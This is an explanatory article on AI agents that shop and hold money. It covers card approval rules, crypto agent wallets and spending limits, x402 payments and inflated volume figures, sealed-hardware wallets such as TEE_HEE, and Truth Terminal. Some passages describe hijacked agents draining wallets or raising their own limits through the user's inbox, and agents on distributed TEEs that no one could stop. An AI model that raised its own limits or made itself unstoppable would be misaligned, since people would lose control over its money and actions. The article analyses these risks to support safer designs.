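Agent shopping is growing quickly, but in July 2026 Fortune (2026) put it at only a tiny percentage of online commerce. The number of people with an agent that could shop for them has risen sharply since then. Mark Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts with Muse, Meta's personal agent, in a month and a half (CNA, "Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy", October 2026). On 2 December, OpenAI opened dots to subscribers paying $20 a month. These figures measure access to agents and give little indication of how many people let them buy anything.

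Shops block agents both deliberately and by accident. Many websites have spent years building defences against automated checkouts, for example to stop resellers buying up concert tickets, and these defences can also stop an agent acting for a willing customer. Pogorelec (2026), in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*, concludes that merchants will have to make most of the changes. OpenAI asks them to recognise Web Bot Auth, a way for an agent to prove its identity by signing its requests, and to work with their payment companies on identifying agent purchases. OpenAI is also working with four fraud-detection companies whose software might otherwise reject these purchases.

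Better identification does not get agents into shops that want to keep them out, and it may make blocking easier, because a shop that can recognise OpenAI's agents can refuse them specifically. Amazon blocks purchases by Muse and other outside agents, and United Airlines' restrictions extend to agents that come through travel agencies and price-comparison sites. Retailers have a commercial reason to resist, since a customer who sends an agent sees no advertisements or suggestions for other products.

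Banks and brokers have more to lose than shops if they admit a faulty agent. A shop may have to accept a return, but at a broker the agent could put a customer's savings into the wrong investment. Constantin reports that JPMorgan and the broker Charles Schwab are blocking AI agents. Yet credit cards from Chase, JPMorgan's consumer bank, work in ChatGPT Wallet. It is sensible to allow card purchases while blocking agents from accounts, because an agent with access to an account can put everything in it at risk, rather than the cost of one order.

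### Approving the purchase or the instruction

When a user must approve every purchase, they see the order before any money moves. If the agent has chosen the wrong item, the user can decline it without returning anything or arguing with a bank. An order from a hijacked agent also needs the user's approval. Each approval leaves a simple record of the item, price and shop the user agreed to.

*Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026) argues that the requirement for users to approve every purchase will not and should not last. Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School and the founder of Integria AI, calls an agent that needs such approval "a faster checkout button, not an agent". An agent that must wake its user to buy concert tickets will often miss them. Wagman wants users to approve the instruction and let the agent handle the transactions.

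Axios reported in June that Visa's partnership with OpenAI also aims to let agents complete purchases without the user checking out manually each time. Visa proposes to keep some control through spending limits and approval thresholds, so that cheap purchases go through automatically and expensive ones need the user's approval. Visa has a commercial interest in requiring fewer approvals, because it earns fees on card payments and loses them whenever a user ignores an approval request.

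Wagman gives the example of a family holiday with a $5,000 budget. The agent books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, then accepts an offer from the airline's agent that quietly removes the checked bags. Every payment is within budget, and the companies all deliver what the agent ordered.

Requiring approval for each purchase would probably have caught the mistake with the flights, since most people would notice the wrong dates. It would have helped less with the hotel, because a payment screen with a name and a price does not show the distance to the beach. The missing bags would also have been easy to overlook. People pay less attention as requests pile up, and someone approving the sixth booking of the evening may just press the button.

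Approving only the instruction would have caught some of these mistakes, but not all. Wagman wants mandates to include priorities and conditions such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". Code could enforce that condition if airlines labelled their fares consistently, and it could enforce a maximum distance from the beach if the user thought to set one. But users rarely list everything they care about in advance, and a signature cannot show that the agent understood the rest. Wagman accepts this and also wants rules on who bears the loss. Wagman's proposal includes a duty of loyalty too, because an agent would have a reason to favour merchants that paid its provider.

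People disagree partly because they have different purchases in mind. A repeat order for the same cat food is easy to approve in advance, because code can check the product and the price, and a mistake costs little. A holiday is harder, because most of what matters is difficult to write down and much of the cost is nonrefundable. PayBox, a wallet that the cryptocurrency company MoonPay launched in July 2026, already lets users restrict an agent to purchases under $100 or ask for a notification before each purchase.

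An approval threshold for each purchase, like a budget that covers only one session, does not limit total spending. If an agent needs approval only above $50, it can make 20 purchases of $49 and spend $980 without asking. The user also needs a short expiry and a cap on the total, which the bank or credential provider should enforce. With a cap of $150 a week, the agent could make only three of those purchases each week before it had to ask.

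## Cryptocurrency wallets that agents can spend from

A blockchain has no bank to enforce a spending cap, such as $150 a week. The network accepts any transfer with a valid signature, so a principal has to control what the agent can sign, or keep the money in a smart contract that checks each payment. Agent wallets differ mainly in who holds the private key. The agent may be able to read the key, or a company may hold it and apply spending rules. The agent may instead have a limited key to a smart contract, or the wallet may need a person's signature as well as the agent's.

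### The agent can read the key

In the simplest arrangement, the private key sits in a file that the agent's software can open. The agent can then send any amount to any address at any time, even if its instructions forbid it.

According to a post on Binance's website, many agent projects keep private keys on disk or write them into the agent's code, which has already led to thefts and accidental losses. Keys can also leak in transit. BlockEden.xyz (2026), a blog about blockchain infrastructure, cites an investigation by the news site CoinDesk into services that relay messages between agents, AI models and tools. CoinDesk documented 26 of these services inserting malicious commands to steal credentials and drain wallets.

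A thief with a copied key can take all the money in a $10,000 wallet in one transfer. The principal has to move the money to a new address before the thief takes it, and redirect anyone who pays into the old one, because the thief can take later deposits too. The balance is the only firm limit on the loss, so a wallet with a readable key should hold no more than the agent needs for the next day or two.

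### A company holds the key

A company that holds a wallet's key can check each of the agent's requests against the principal's rules before signing. Coinbase, a US cryptocurrency exchange, launched wallets of this kind in February 2026. *Introducing Agentic Wallets* (Reppel and Nickerson, 2026) describes spending caps for each transaction and each session, and automatic screening that blocks high-risk transfers. Coinbase keeps the keys in sealed hardware, where the agent cannot read them.

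Circle, the company that issues the USDC stablecoin, splits a wallet's key into two shares and holds one of them. Signing a payment requires both, so Circle can refuse a payment but cannot move the money without the user's share. The agent sees neither share. If the user sets no limit, Circle allows the wallet to send up to 100 USDC (about $100) a month.

The details of a wallet's spending rules matter as much as the amounts. Solana's payment service lets a customer list up to 500 approved addresses for a wallet. This can protect the money better than a cap because a thief's address won't be on the list, but an empty list allows every address. The service also applies its daily cap to each token separately. With a cap of 1,000, a wallet can send 1,000 USDC and 1,000 SOL, Solana's own currency, on the same day. If SOL were worth $100, those transfers would total $101,000 instead of $1,000.

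Someone who steals the agent's login can spend as the agent could, within the same rules, even though there is no readable key to copy. For Circle's wallets, Stablecoin Insider recommends tightening the limits and then logging the agent out. It warns against using the reset command in an emergency, because that command restores the default limits, which may be higher.

Circle confirms each change of limits with a one-time code sent to the email address for the agent's session. Many personal agents can read their user's email. An agent with access to that inbox, or anyone who hijacked the agent, could approve a higher limit, so the codes should go to an account that the agent cannot open.

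Coinbase users can export their private keys, according to the post on Binance's website. This protects them if Coinbase closes or refuses to serve them. However, Coinbase enforces the limits when it signs, so anyone with an exported key can bypass them by signing without Coinbase. If a user saves the exported key on the agent's computer, the agent may be able to read it and do the same.

### A smart account gives the agent a session key

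A smart account is a blockchain wallet run by a smart contract, which can enforce limits in code. The owner keeps the main key and gives the agent a session key, which lets the agent spend only within set limits and for a set time. BlockEden.xyz compares the session key to a valet key, which lets a parking attendant drive a car slowly but not open the boot.

*SoK: Blockchain Agent-to-Agent Payments* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent makes a payment under ERC-4337, a standard for smart accounts. The agent signs a request and submits it to the network. Before any money moves, the account's code checks the signature and whatever else the owner has specified, such as the amount, the total spent so far or the expiry time. If a check fails, the payment does not happen. A newer standard, EIP-7702, lets an ordinary blockchain address work temporarily as a smart account.

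A wallet product may not offer every limit an owner wants. *Use Spend Permissions*, a guide from Base, the blockchain that Coinbase developed, lists what an owner can set: who may spend, which token, how much per period, how long each period lasts, and when the permission starts and ends. The list does not include a maximum per payment, so an agent allowed $200 a day could spend it all at once. An owner who wanted to cap each payment at $50 would need to add another rule.

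A token allowance is a simpler alternative. The owner uses the token's smart contract to let another address take up to a certain amount. A standard allowance of $200 does not refill the next day, so it suits a single task better than a regular expense.

The owner can revoke a spend permission on Base by approving a revocation in their wallet. The app or agent that holds the permission can also give it up. Payments under the permission fail once the network has processed the revocation, and the owner doesn't have to move the remaining money. The permission may not appear on the blockchain until its first use, so an owner should keep a record of what they have signed.

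The owner should keep the main key off any computer the agent can use, because a thief who copies it can change the rules or empty the account. A thief who copies only the session key can spend no more than the agent could have.

### How much a stolen session key can cost

Suppose a smart account holds $10,000, and its session key allows $50 a payment and $200 a day for seven days. If the daily limit applies exactly seven times before the key expires, a thief who steals the key can take at most 7 × $200 = $1,400 of the $10,000. The $50 cap does not reduce that total, but the thief would need at least 28 payments to take it all, which gives the owner more chances to notice.

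Suppose that someone steals the key as soon as it becomes active, at 6 p.m. on Monday, and the owner revokes it 36 hours later, at 6 a.m. on Wednesday. If the daily limit resets at midnight, the thief can take $200 on each of three calendar days, for a total of $600. If the account instead counted 24-hour periods from 6 p.m. on Monday, only two periods would have begun by the time the key was revoked, and the loss would be $400.

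The same problem affects the total for the week. A key that works from 6 p.m. on Monday until 6 p.m. the following Monday touches eight calendar days, so with a midnight reset it can lose $1,600. The general rule is:

maximum loss = daily limit × number of daily periods in which the key works

The account's balance also limits the loss. To keep the loss to $1,400, the owner can have the key take effect at midnight, count days from the key's start time or cap the total.

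A midnight reset also lets a thief spend $200 at 11:59 p.m. and another $200 two minutes later. Solana's service resets its limits at midnight UTC, which is 7 p.m. in New York in winter. Circle prevents this with a rolling window that counts everything the wallet has sent in the past 24 hours.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how the two technologies interact, suggests adding circuit breakers, which suspend an agent's permissions when it spends unusually fast. In this example, a rule that paused the key after two payments in ten minutes could limit a thief making rapid payments to $100. It would also interrupt an agent with a good reason to buy three things in a row.

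### A person must sign too

A multi-signature wallet releases money only when enough of its key holders have signed. Suppose a wallet needs two signatures out of three, and the agent, the principal and a colleague hold one key each. The agent can choose a seller, prepare a payment and sign it, but no money moves until one of the two people signs as well.

A thief who copies the agent's key cannot take any of the $10,000 without a second signature. The principal and the colleague can stop the agent by declining to sign, and can then sign together to replace its key. The colleague's key is also a backup, because if the wallet had only two keys and needed both, losing either one would lock up the money.

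The arrangement fails if the agent can use two of the keys, for example because the principal keeps one in a password manager the agent can open. It also fails if the person signs without looking, because a hijacked agent could describe a payment to a thief as a routine bill. The person should check the address and amount in their own wallet software instead of relying on the agent's summary.

Circle's split key also needs two shares, but once the user has set the limits, the software can complete payments within them without a person approving each one.

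Requiring a human signature for every payment has the same drawbacks as requiring approval for every card purchase. One compromise is to let the agent make payments of up to $50 with a session key and require a person's signature for anything larger. Another is for the owner to approve each recipient once. According to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Gain Wallet Access on Base*, Binance Wallet lets owners approve the destinations of an agent's transfers and set spending limits.

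### How an x402 payment works

Coinbase's and Circle's agent wallets can both pay through x402. Coinbase developed the standard, and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, now governs it, according to OpenZeppelin (2026). Suppose an agent wants a weather forecast that costs one cent:

1. The agent requests the forecast from the seller's server.
2. The server replies with HTTP status code 402, "Payment Required", and states the price, the token it accepts and the address to pay.
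3. The agent's wallet signs an authorisation to transfer one cent in USDC to that address. The agent repeats its request with the authorisation attached.
4. A facilitator, a company that processes x402 payments, checks the authorisation and submits the transfer to the blockchain. It also pays the network fee.
5. The transfer settles, and the server sends the forecast.

The wallet's spending rules have to stop a bad payment at the third step, before the authorisation goes out. The facilitator cannot redirect the money, because the signature covers the amount and the recipient.

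The agent pays before it receives anything. *A402* (2026) points out that facilitators submit payments without verifying that the seller has done the work, and proposes a system that ties payment to the work being done. Under x402, a seller can take a one-cent payment and return an error. Losing one cent matters little to most people, but an agent stuck in a loop could pay the same broken service thousands of times.

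Sellers can also ask for permission to charge up to a maximum price, but few do. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found 11 addresses on Base advertising this option, which together earned at most $1,041.

### Why developers choose cryptocurrency

The most common argument for cryptocurrency is that card fees are too high for tiny payments. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) cites Stripe's standard US online rate of 2.9% plus 30 cents. At that rate, the fee exceeds the price of anything sold for less than about 31 cents. A seller who took a card payment for the one-cent forecast would lose 29 cents.

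Blockchain fees are much lower. Ling and colleagues estimate that about 136.7 million x402 payments on Base cost $355,583 in network fees, or roughly a quarter of a cent each. That is still more than twice the price of a service that charges a tenth of a cent. Such small payments make sense only while facilitators absorb the fee, or if a company settles many of them together, as Circle does for payments as small as a millionth of a dollar.

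An agent with a funded wallet can also find a service, pay for it and use it within seconds, without opening an account with the seller or getting an API key. Dune, which sells blockchain data, lets agents buy query credits for five cents each without a Dune account.

Developers also value blockchains because they settle payments at any hour, including nights and weekends. Card payments commonly take one to three business days to settle. This delay matters more to sellers than to buyers, because a card issuer can approve a purchase at any time, but the seller gets the money later. Round-the-clock settlement would most benefit an agent that has to spend what it has just earned.

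Allen and colleagues reply that none of this automation requires a blockchain, because software already makes payments through conventional financial systems. They also reject the claim that a wallet makes an agent autonomous, since whoever runs the agent's servers can still shut it down. They argue that supporters of cryptocurrency should compare its costs and benefits with those of conventional payments, not just show that agents can use it.

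The argument about card fees also depends on each purchase being a separate card payment. If a user deposits $10 with the weather service by card, the fee is 59 cents. That is about 0.06 cents per forecast over 1,000 forecasts, less than the blockchain fee. Prepaid accounts become awkward when an agent uses many sellers. An agent that tried 100 services would need $1,000 in deposits, most of which it might never use.

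Payment companies are trying to solve this too. The Machine Payments Protocol, from Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo, lets an agent authorise a spending limit once and then make many small payments against it. It supports ordinary money as well as stablecoins, and Visa has contributed a version for cards. Mastercard designed Agent Pay for Machines for payments as small as fractions of a cent, according to Adebayo (2026), in *AI agents are learning to spend money. Who will handle the payments?*

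The case for cryptocurrency is therefore strongest for small, one-off purchases from sellers the agent has never used before. Allen and colleagues add that a blockchain can process an agent's payments the same way as a person's, which is an advantage when some shops and banks block agents. In practice, this equal treatment is limited because most agents pay in stablecoins that an issuer can freeze.

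### Who is paying

Reppel and Nickerson predict that agents will buy their own computing, data and storage, creating "truly self-sustaining machine economies". Blockchain payments are public, so researchers can test how far this has happened. In the most useful test, *Who's Actually Paying?*, Hodge (2026) of the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs counted about $52.7 million in 198.9 million x402 payments on three blockchains since May 2025. The average payment was about 26 cents, which is less than Stripe's standard fee for a card payment of that size.

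Hodge first tried to separate commerce from other transfers. TRM removed addresses that paid themselves, bulk payments from only one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten different buyers. This cut the total by about half, to $25.62 million.

It then had to distinguish agents from ordinary scripts, which leave identical records. A permissive test counted payers whose payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size, assuming that an agent tries different services while a script buys the same thing repeatedly. A strict test also required the payer to continue this pattern for months, and either to be listed in a public register of agents or to have paid more than one seller.

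| What TRM counted | Value | Share of all x402 value |
|---|---|---|
| All x402 payments | $52.7 million | 100% |
| Likely commerce | $25.62 million | 49% |
| Agents, permissive test | About $1.9 million | 3.6% |
| Agents, strict test | About $154,000 | 0.3% |

Both tests may miss real agents. Hodge acknowledges that a single-purpose agent, such as one that checks the same price feed every hour, would look like a script. The limit on payment size may matter even more. According to crypto.news, the analysis company Chainalysis found that payments above $1 made up 95% of the value moving through x402 on Base. If so, a test that requires average payments below $1 excludes most of the money, and $1.9 million is not a reliable upper limit.

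Ling and colleagues avoid the problem by checking whether the money reached anyone outside the group of wallets that sent it. They argue that regular timing and identical amounts prove little, because a real agent may pay a fixed price thousands of times, so they traced who funded each wallet and where the money went afterwards. Their study covers 136.7 million payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, from September 2025 to June 2026.

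They found that 21% of the payments were fictitious, because a wallet paid itself or the money circulated in a closed loop. Another 64% were between wallets that appeared to be linked. Some of these payments could come from real customers of a company that manages many wallets, but they are not evidence of independent buyers. In November 2025, three wallets made about 27 million payments to themselves, then stopped within two seconds of each other.

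Such activity needs little money. In the largest group of linked wallets, someone distributed $10,000 among 337 wallets in amounts of $40 or $50. Those wallets made more than 31 million payments to one central address, which returned 98% of what it received to the original funder. The facilitator paid the network fees, so the payments cost their sender almost nothing. This supports the suspicion at the Clifford Chance roundtable that incentives had inflated the early numbers.

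Ling and colleagues estimate that genuine demand was between $187,861 and $20.3 million. The lower figure is what they could trace from apparently independent payers to advertised services, and the upper figure is what they could not show to be fictitious. The range is wide because many recipients are anonymous. Few advertised services had much business. The main catalogue listed 25,163 services on Base, but these shared only 811 receiving addresses, of which only 249 had ever earned at least $10.

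In a self-sustaining machine economy, many agents would also sell services and spend what they earned. Ling and colleagues found almost no payments going both ways. Most money flowed within clusters in which a set of wallets paid one central address, and the 20 largest clusters accounted for 93% of payments. This is evidence against a market in which agents trade with each other, but it doesn't prove that the payments were fake, because ordinary customers paying a shop would produce a similar pattern.

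Looser definitions produce much larger figures for x402. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) counted every payment with the same technical form as x402 on five blockchains in August 2026. Almost all of the $2.6 billion went through a single bridge, a service that moves tokens between blockchains, and almost none came from AI agents. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that such counts run high because an x402 payment looks the same on the blockchain as any other authorised USDC transfer. When Ling and colleagues counted all such transfers on Base, instead of only those through known facilitators, the total rose from $44.1 million to $772.1 million.

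Hodge estimates that the agents TRM identified spend about $5,000 to $11,000 a month through x402, while Steinberger's coding agents used about $43,500 worth of OpenAI's services a day through an ordinary account. Agents already buy a lot from other machines, but mostly through accounts that a person or company opened for them.

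## Wallets whose keys no person holds

With each wallet described so far, a person or company could still reach the money, if only by reading the key in the agent's files. Some developers have tried to prevent this, so that only the agent's software can spend the money. This appeals mostly to outsiders, because someone who sends money to an agent, or bets on what it will do next, may want proof that the agent's maker cannot take the money or act in the agent's name.

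A maker could promise to delete every copy of the key, but nobody else could check. The alternative is to never let people have the key. A program creates it inside a sealed part of a computer, uses it there to sign payments, and has no command for revealing it.

### Sealed hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that protects a program from the rest of the machine and from the machine's owner. Most phones have one to protect the user's face or fingerprint data. A server's administrator can normally read the memory of any program running on it, but in a TEE the processor encrypts that memory, so the administrator sees only scrambled data.

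Outsiders also need to know which program is behind the seal. Remote attestation gives them a way to check:

1. The makers publish the agent's code.
2. They start the agent in the TEE, and the processor computes a hash of the code it has loaded.
3. The agent creates its private key and adds the matching wallet address to the record.
4. The processor signs the hash and the address with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
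5. An outsider computes the hash of the published code and compares the two.

If the hashes match, the outsider knows that the published code controls that address. Someone still has to read the code, because attestation only identifies it. The hashes would match even if the code included a command that emailed the key to the maker.

### TEE_HEE

In the best-known attempt, staff of Nous Research, an AI company, and Flashbots, a research group that works on the Ethereum blockchain, launched an agent called TEE_HEE on 29 October 2024. It posted on X every 30 minutes and could send and receive ether, Ethereum's currency. Its makers contrasted it with Truth Terminal, whose creator also held the passwords and could have acted in its place without anyone noticing.

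To control the wallet, the program only had to create a key and keep it. The X account took more work, because a person can usually recover an account through an email address or a phone number. The makers gave the program an X account and an email account with no recovery options. The program changed both passwords to ones it had generated, removed any phone number and connected apps, and ended all existing sessions. It produced the attestation, which included the name of the X account, only after completing these steps.

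The makers kept some control over the agent. Seven days after launch, the program was to print the account credentials to a log, so that they could recover the account or pass it to another AI. Their announcement describes no such timed release for the wallet key. The makers could also switch off the single machine that ran the agent. The language model ran elsewhere, and the agent reached it through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to AI models. The makers acknowledged that they were trusting OpenRouter to handle those requests faithfully.

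Outsiders could verify much of this, but Phala's *truth of AI Agent* describes two gaps. Phala, which makes the software that ran TEE_HEE inside the TEE, had not yet made its operating system fully reproducible. An outsider who rebuilt it from the source code might get a different hash, and had to inspect the finished version instead. The file that specified which program to start also contained secret credentials, so the makers could not publish it. Phala used a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to show that a file has some property without revealing the file, to show that it named the right program. The other settings in the file stayed hidden.

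TEE_HEE's first post gave its wallet address. About an hour and a half after the launch, someone created a memecoin (a cryptocurrency based on a joke or trend) called $TEE. According to Deep Tide TechFlow's *The counterattack of ETH AI Meme* (2024), the token's market value approached $50 million within six hours and then fell to $20 million. The first address to send money to the agent's wallet had also bought $TEE very early. TEE_HEE's makers denied any connection with the token, and Phala argued that the attestation confirmed this. The attestation could show that the agent's code had not issued the token, but it did not cover what people did with their own wallets.

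TEE_HEE was a week-long demonstration of a sealed X account with a wallet attached. The agent's exclusive control of the account ended by design on 5 November. Developers were still changing the project's public code two days later, according to the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms (2024).

### Where the seal can fail

Within a year, researchers disproved Phala's 2024 claim that even hackers with physical access to the hardware could not tamper with the agent. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an article by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, describes two attacks from autumn 2025 that each needed about $1,000 of equipment. WireTap extracted an attestation key from an older kind of Intel TEE in under 45 minutes. TEE.fail took about 15 minutes and worked on Intel TDX, the kind that TEE_HEE used.

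With a stolen attestation key, a maker could run an agent on an ordinary computer, read its wallet key, and show outsiders a forged attestation. This is a serious weakness because the TEE is supposed to keep the wallet key from the maker, who may well own the machine. Intel says its TEEs are not meant to withstand such attacks, and it cannot fix the problem with an update.

Attackers can exploit some flaws without physical access to the computer. Allen and colleagues describe the ÆPIC Leak, a mistake in Intel's processors that let an attacker extract secrets from sealed programs using software alone. Manufacturers can usually patch flaws like this, but a patch does not protect a wallet if someone has already copied its key.

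A maker who rents the machine from a large cloud company cannot easily attach equipment to it. Outsiders then have to trust the cloud company and know that the agent is running on that company's machines. The Ritual employee found that attestations from Google's TDX machines did not prove that the agent was running at Google. Anyone could download Google's published startup software, run it on their own TDX machine and get an attestation that looked the same.

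A cloud provider, or anyone else who runs the machine, may also be able to interrupt a TEE and restore an earlier saved state. Allen and colleagues point out that this erases whatever the agent has remembered since then. It does not undo payments recorded on the blockchain, so if an agent pays a $100 bill and its operator then restores the state from before the payment, the agent may pay again unless it checks the blockchain first.

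If nobody can change the agent's code, nobody can correct its mistakes. But a maker who can install a new version that inherits the key can also add a command that reveals the key. The new code would have a different hash, but outsiders would have to notice the change before the money moved. A compulsory waiting period between publishing an update and installing it would give them time to do so, but would also delay urgent repairs.

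The seal also doesn't protect decisions made outside it. If a sealed program lets a language model choose its payments, and the model runs on a company's servers, then anyone who can alter the model's replies can direct the money without seeing the key. One remedy is to seal the model too. *TEE.CEO*, a later project posted on Flashbots' forum, ran a model on an Nvidia H200, a chip for AI computing that has its own TEE. Sealing slows a small language model by less than 7% and larger ones hardly at all, according to figures Allen and colleagues cite. But a developer can seal a model only if its weights (the numbers that make it up) are available to download or the company that owns it helps.

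### Controlling the money and controlling the agent

Hu, Liu and Rong (2025), in *Trustless Autonomy*, call agents like these "self-sovereign" because they own the keys to their wallets and control their own accounts. Allen and colleagues argue that a wallet does not make an agent autonomous in either of the word's two senses. In AI research, an autonomous system acts on what it perceives and learns, instead of following fixed rules. In blockchain, an autonomous program is one that people cannot tamper with, censor or shut down. A wallet only automates payment, by letting an agent pay without waiting for someone's approval.

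A sealed wallet prevents some tampering, unlike the wallets they had in mind. Whether it makes an agent independent depends on who can spend the money and, separately, on who can stop the agent.

| Arrangement | Can a person spend the money? | Can a person stop the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Readable key on the maker's server | Yes | Yes |
| Key and agent in a TEE on one machine | Only if the seal fails | Yes |
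| Company holds the key, agent runs on many independent machines | Yes, through the company | Only if enough of the machines' owners cooperate |
| Key and agent in TEEs on many independent machines | Only if the seal fails | Only if enough of the machines' owners cooperate |

TEE_HEE belongs in the second row, and its makers said openly that they could unplug it. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (Suzuki, 2026) describes an agent that ran for 2.36 days on a test version of the Solana blockchain. That agent is closer to the first row, because no TEE kept its key from the operator. Suzuki derived the weights of a tiny neural network from the agent's private key, so that the blockchain would reject a substitute network. Suzuki accepts that an operator could still halt or seize the agent, because everything ran on one host.

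Marvin Tong of Phala developed Spore.fun, which gave a population of agents their own finances. Each agent issued a token and could produce two "child" agents once the token's total valuation reached $500,000, according to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025). Agents that failed to make money were supposed to delete themselves. Hu and Rong studied the project in *Spore in the Wild* (2025) as an experiment in open-ended evolution, meaning the continuous appearance of new forms, which earlier closed simulations had failed to sustain.

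People had a large part in this. Buyers set the value of each token, and a parent's token holders voted on what its children would be like. The $500,000 was a valuation, the latest token price multiplied by the number of tokens, so an agent could have had far less to spend. The agents ran on Phala's own TEE servers, so the company could have switched them off, although it describes them as evolving without human intervention.

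The objection is much weaker for the fourth row. Marino and Juels describe a partnership between ElizaOS, a toolkit for building agents, and Oasis, a blockchain network made up of TEEs on many machines. Developers can use it to run agents that no single server owner controls. Marino and Juels argue that if such an agent also hid who was behind it, there might be no way to identify or disable it. Juels also co-edited the survey by Allen and colleagues, which also lists "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the dangers of combining AI with cryptocurrency. The two positions are compatible, because a wallet alone does not make an agent hard to stop, but hosting the agent on many independent machines might.

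Even then, the agent needs more than a host. *on the loose*, an essay on AI systems without human owners, takes several requirements from the AI safety researcher Dawn Song and her co-authors. The agent must decide for itself what to do, pay for its own computing, and be able to move its weights and code between machines. A wallet helps it pay for computing. An agent that rents access to an AI company's model fails the requirement to move between machines, even if the rest of its software runs on many of them, because the company can close its account.

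Spreading an agent across machines also makes its key harder to protect. Suppose each machine has a 1% chance per year of leaking its secrets, independently of the others. If ten machines each hold the full key, the chance that at least one leaks it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. If the key is instead split so that any seven of the ten machines can sign together, a thief needs to break into seven, and the agent can still pay if three are switched off.

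### Money nobody can move

The operator of a sealed wallet cannot take its balance but can make it permanently unspendable. Suppose a sealed agent holds ether worth $5,000, and its operator switches the machine off. The ether stays publicly visible at its address, but nobody can spend it. Some programs save an encrypted copy of the key that the same code can decrypt on the same processor, so a restart restores access. If the agent kept the key only in memory, or the processor breaks, nobody can ever spend the ether.

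Fairblock's *Unruggable AI* describes a shared backup in which several computers each hold part of what is needed to recover the key. If certain conditions are met, they can supply the key to a new TEE running the same code. This keeps the money accessible if a machine breaks, but it also gives attackers another way to get the key. An attacker might use a forged attestation to make the computers release it to a fake TEE. In a similar attack, the WireTap researchers used a forged attestation to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain that relies on TEEs, and received the network's master secret.

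Another option is to keep the money in a smart contract, which could, for example, let the agent spend freely but send the balance to its principal if the agent makes no payment for 30 days. This recovers the $5,000 after a breakdown, but it also lets a principal who runs the machine collect the money by unplugging it for a month, which defeats the purpose of the seal. Naming a charity as the recipient would remove the principal's incentive to do this.

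An agent can also outlast the person responsible for it, which is the subject of *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026). A sealed agent on a network of independent machines could keep spending after its principal dies, and the heirs would have no key to inherit.

An agent's address can still receive tokens after the agent has stopped, so if the key is gone, any that admirers send there are also lost.

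## Truth Terminal, the chatbot that was given a fortune

Truth Terminal is a chatbot that posts jokes and strange pronouncements on X. In late 2024, strangers sent its cryptocurrency wallet hundreds of different tokens. The tokens' quoted value eventually reached tens of millions of dollars, and headlines called the bot the first AI millionaire. Unlike TEE_HEE, it never had exclusive control of its account or its wallet. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, managed the money and chose which of its posts appeared.

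### The chatbot and the $50,000 grant

Ayrey, an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand, spent part of early 2024 talking to Claude Opus, an AI model from Anthropic. He then set up two copies of it to talk to each other without him. Blake Dodge's article *Slop World*, which draws on an interview with Ayrey, reports about 9,000 of these conversations. In one, the models made up a religion about "goatse", a notorious obscene image from the early web.

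Ayrey next trained a model on his own conversations with Claude, hoping it would imitate him. A coding mistake filled the training data with exchanges in which Claude had refused a request, and the model became a crude, attention-seeking version of him that kept bringing up the goatse religion. In *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, Agnew identifies the underlying model as Llama 70b, which anyone can download and modify. Ayrey estimated that about 500 megabytes of data had been enough to teach it his way of seeing things.

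The bot's X account dates from June 2024, though Burt Helm in The Information puts the launch in spring and Dodge puts it in July. The bot had only a few dozen followers when Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, began chatting with it in public.

In July the two discussed a grant. According to International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding*, the bot asked for its own processor, $10,000 to $15,000 for "AI tunings" and $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security". It also mentioned a plan to launch a token that only people who had engaged enough with the bot could buy. Andreessen called the terms acceptable and sent $50,000 in bitcoin, and Ayrey confirmed that it had arrived. Unlike most of what came later, the whole grant could have been sold at close to its quoted price, because bitcoin trades in high volume.

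### GOAT and the gifts that followed

On 10 October 2024, an anonymous account created a memecoin called Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT, on Pump.fun, a website for launching tokens on the Solana blockchain. The name came from the bot's posts. *Truth Terminal* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024) attributes the token to an anonymous developer, and Arkham's *Terminal Of Truths* (2024) reports that Andreessen denied owning GOAT or having any connection with it.

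Truth Terminal endorsed GOAT, and an X user asked for an address to send some to. The bot's account posted one on 12 October, according to Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site. GOAT's market value passed $300 million within six days of its launch and later peaked at about $1.3 billion.

Other people then sent the wallet tokens of their own, which they had no way to take back. Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal's largest holding* compares the wallet to a billboard. Anyone looking up the famous address would see the name of every token in it, so promoters could advertise a token by donating some. The wallet soon held more than 300 kinds of token, most of them with no real value.

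Some donors tried to fit their tokens to the bot's story. Fans searched the logs of the two Claude models and found an outline for a token called SCOOP, with half the supply reserved for a character called Tim. They launched SCOOP and sent that share to Truth Terminal. Its quoted value exceeded $7 million one morning and fell to $4.4 million the same day.

A mention by the bot could help a token more than being held in its wallet. When Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of Coinbase, offered to help it set up a wallet, the bot replied by asking what species "Russell" was. Traders guessed that this meant Armstrong's dog, and the price of a memecoin called RUSSELL jumped. People also pressured the bot into endorsing tokens. According to Dodge, it once posted about a token after an account threatened to throw it into a bathtub with a microwave. Ayrey eventually built a filter to reduce the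 bot's exposure to cryptocurrency promoters.

### Who controlled the posts and the wallet

The Block's *AI memecoins endorsed by the Truth Terminal chatbot see double-digit price drop* describes the bot as able to post "without human intervention". Ayrey said that it wrote its own posts, but he was also its editor. He told Agnew that he chose among branches of possible text and steered towards the novel ones. Lazar (2024), in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent*, adds that Ayrey filtered out racism and selected which posts the bot replied to. He could keep anything the bot wrote from appearing, including an endorsement or a wallet address.

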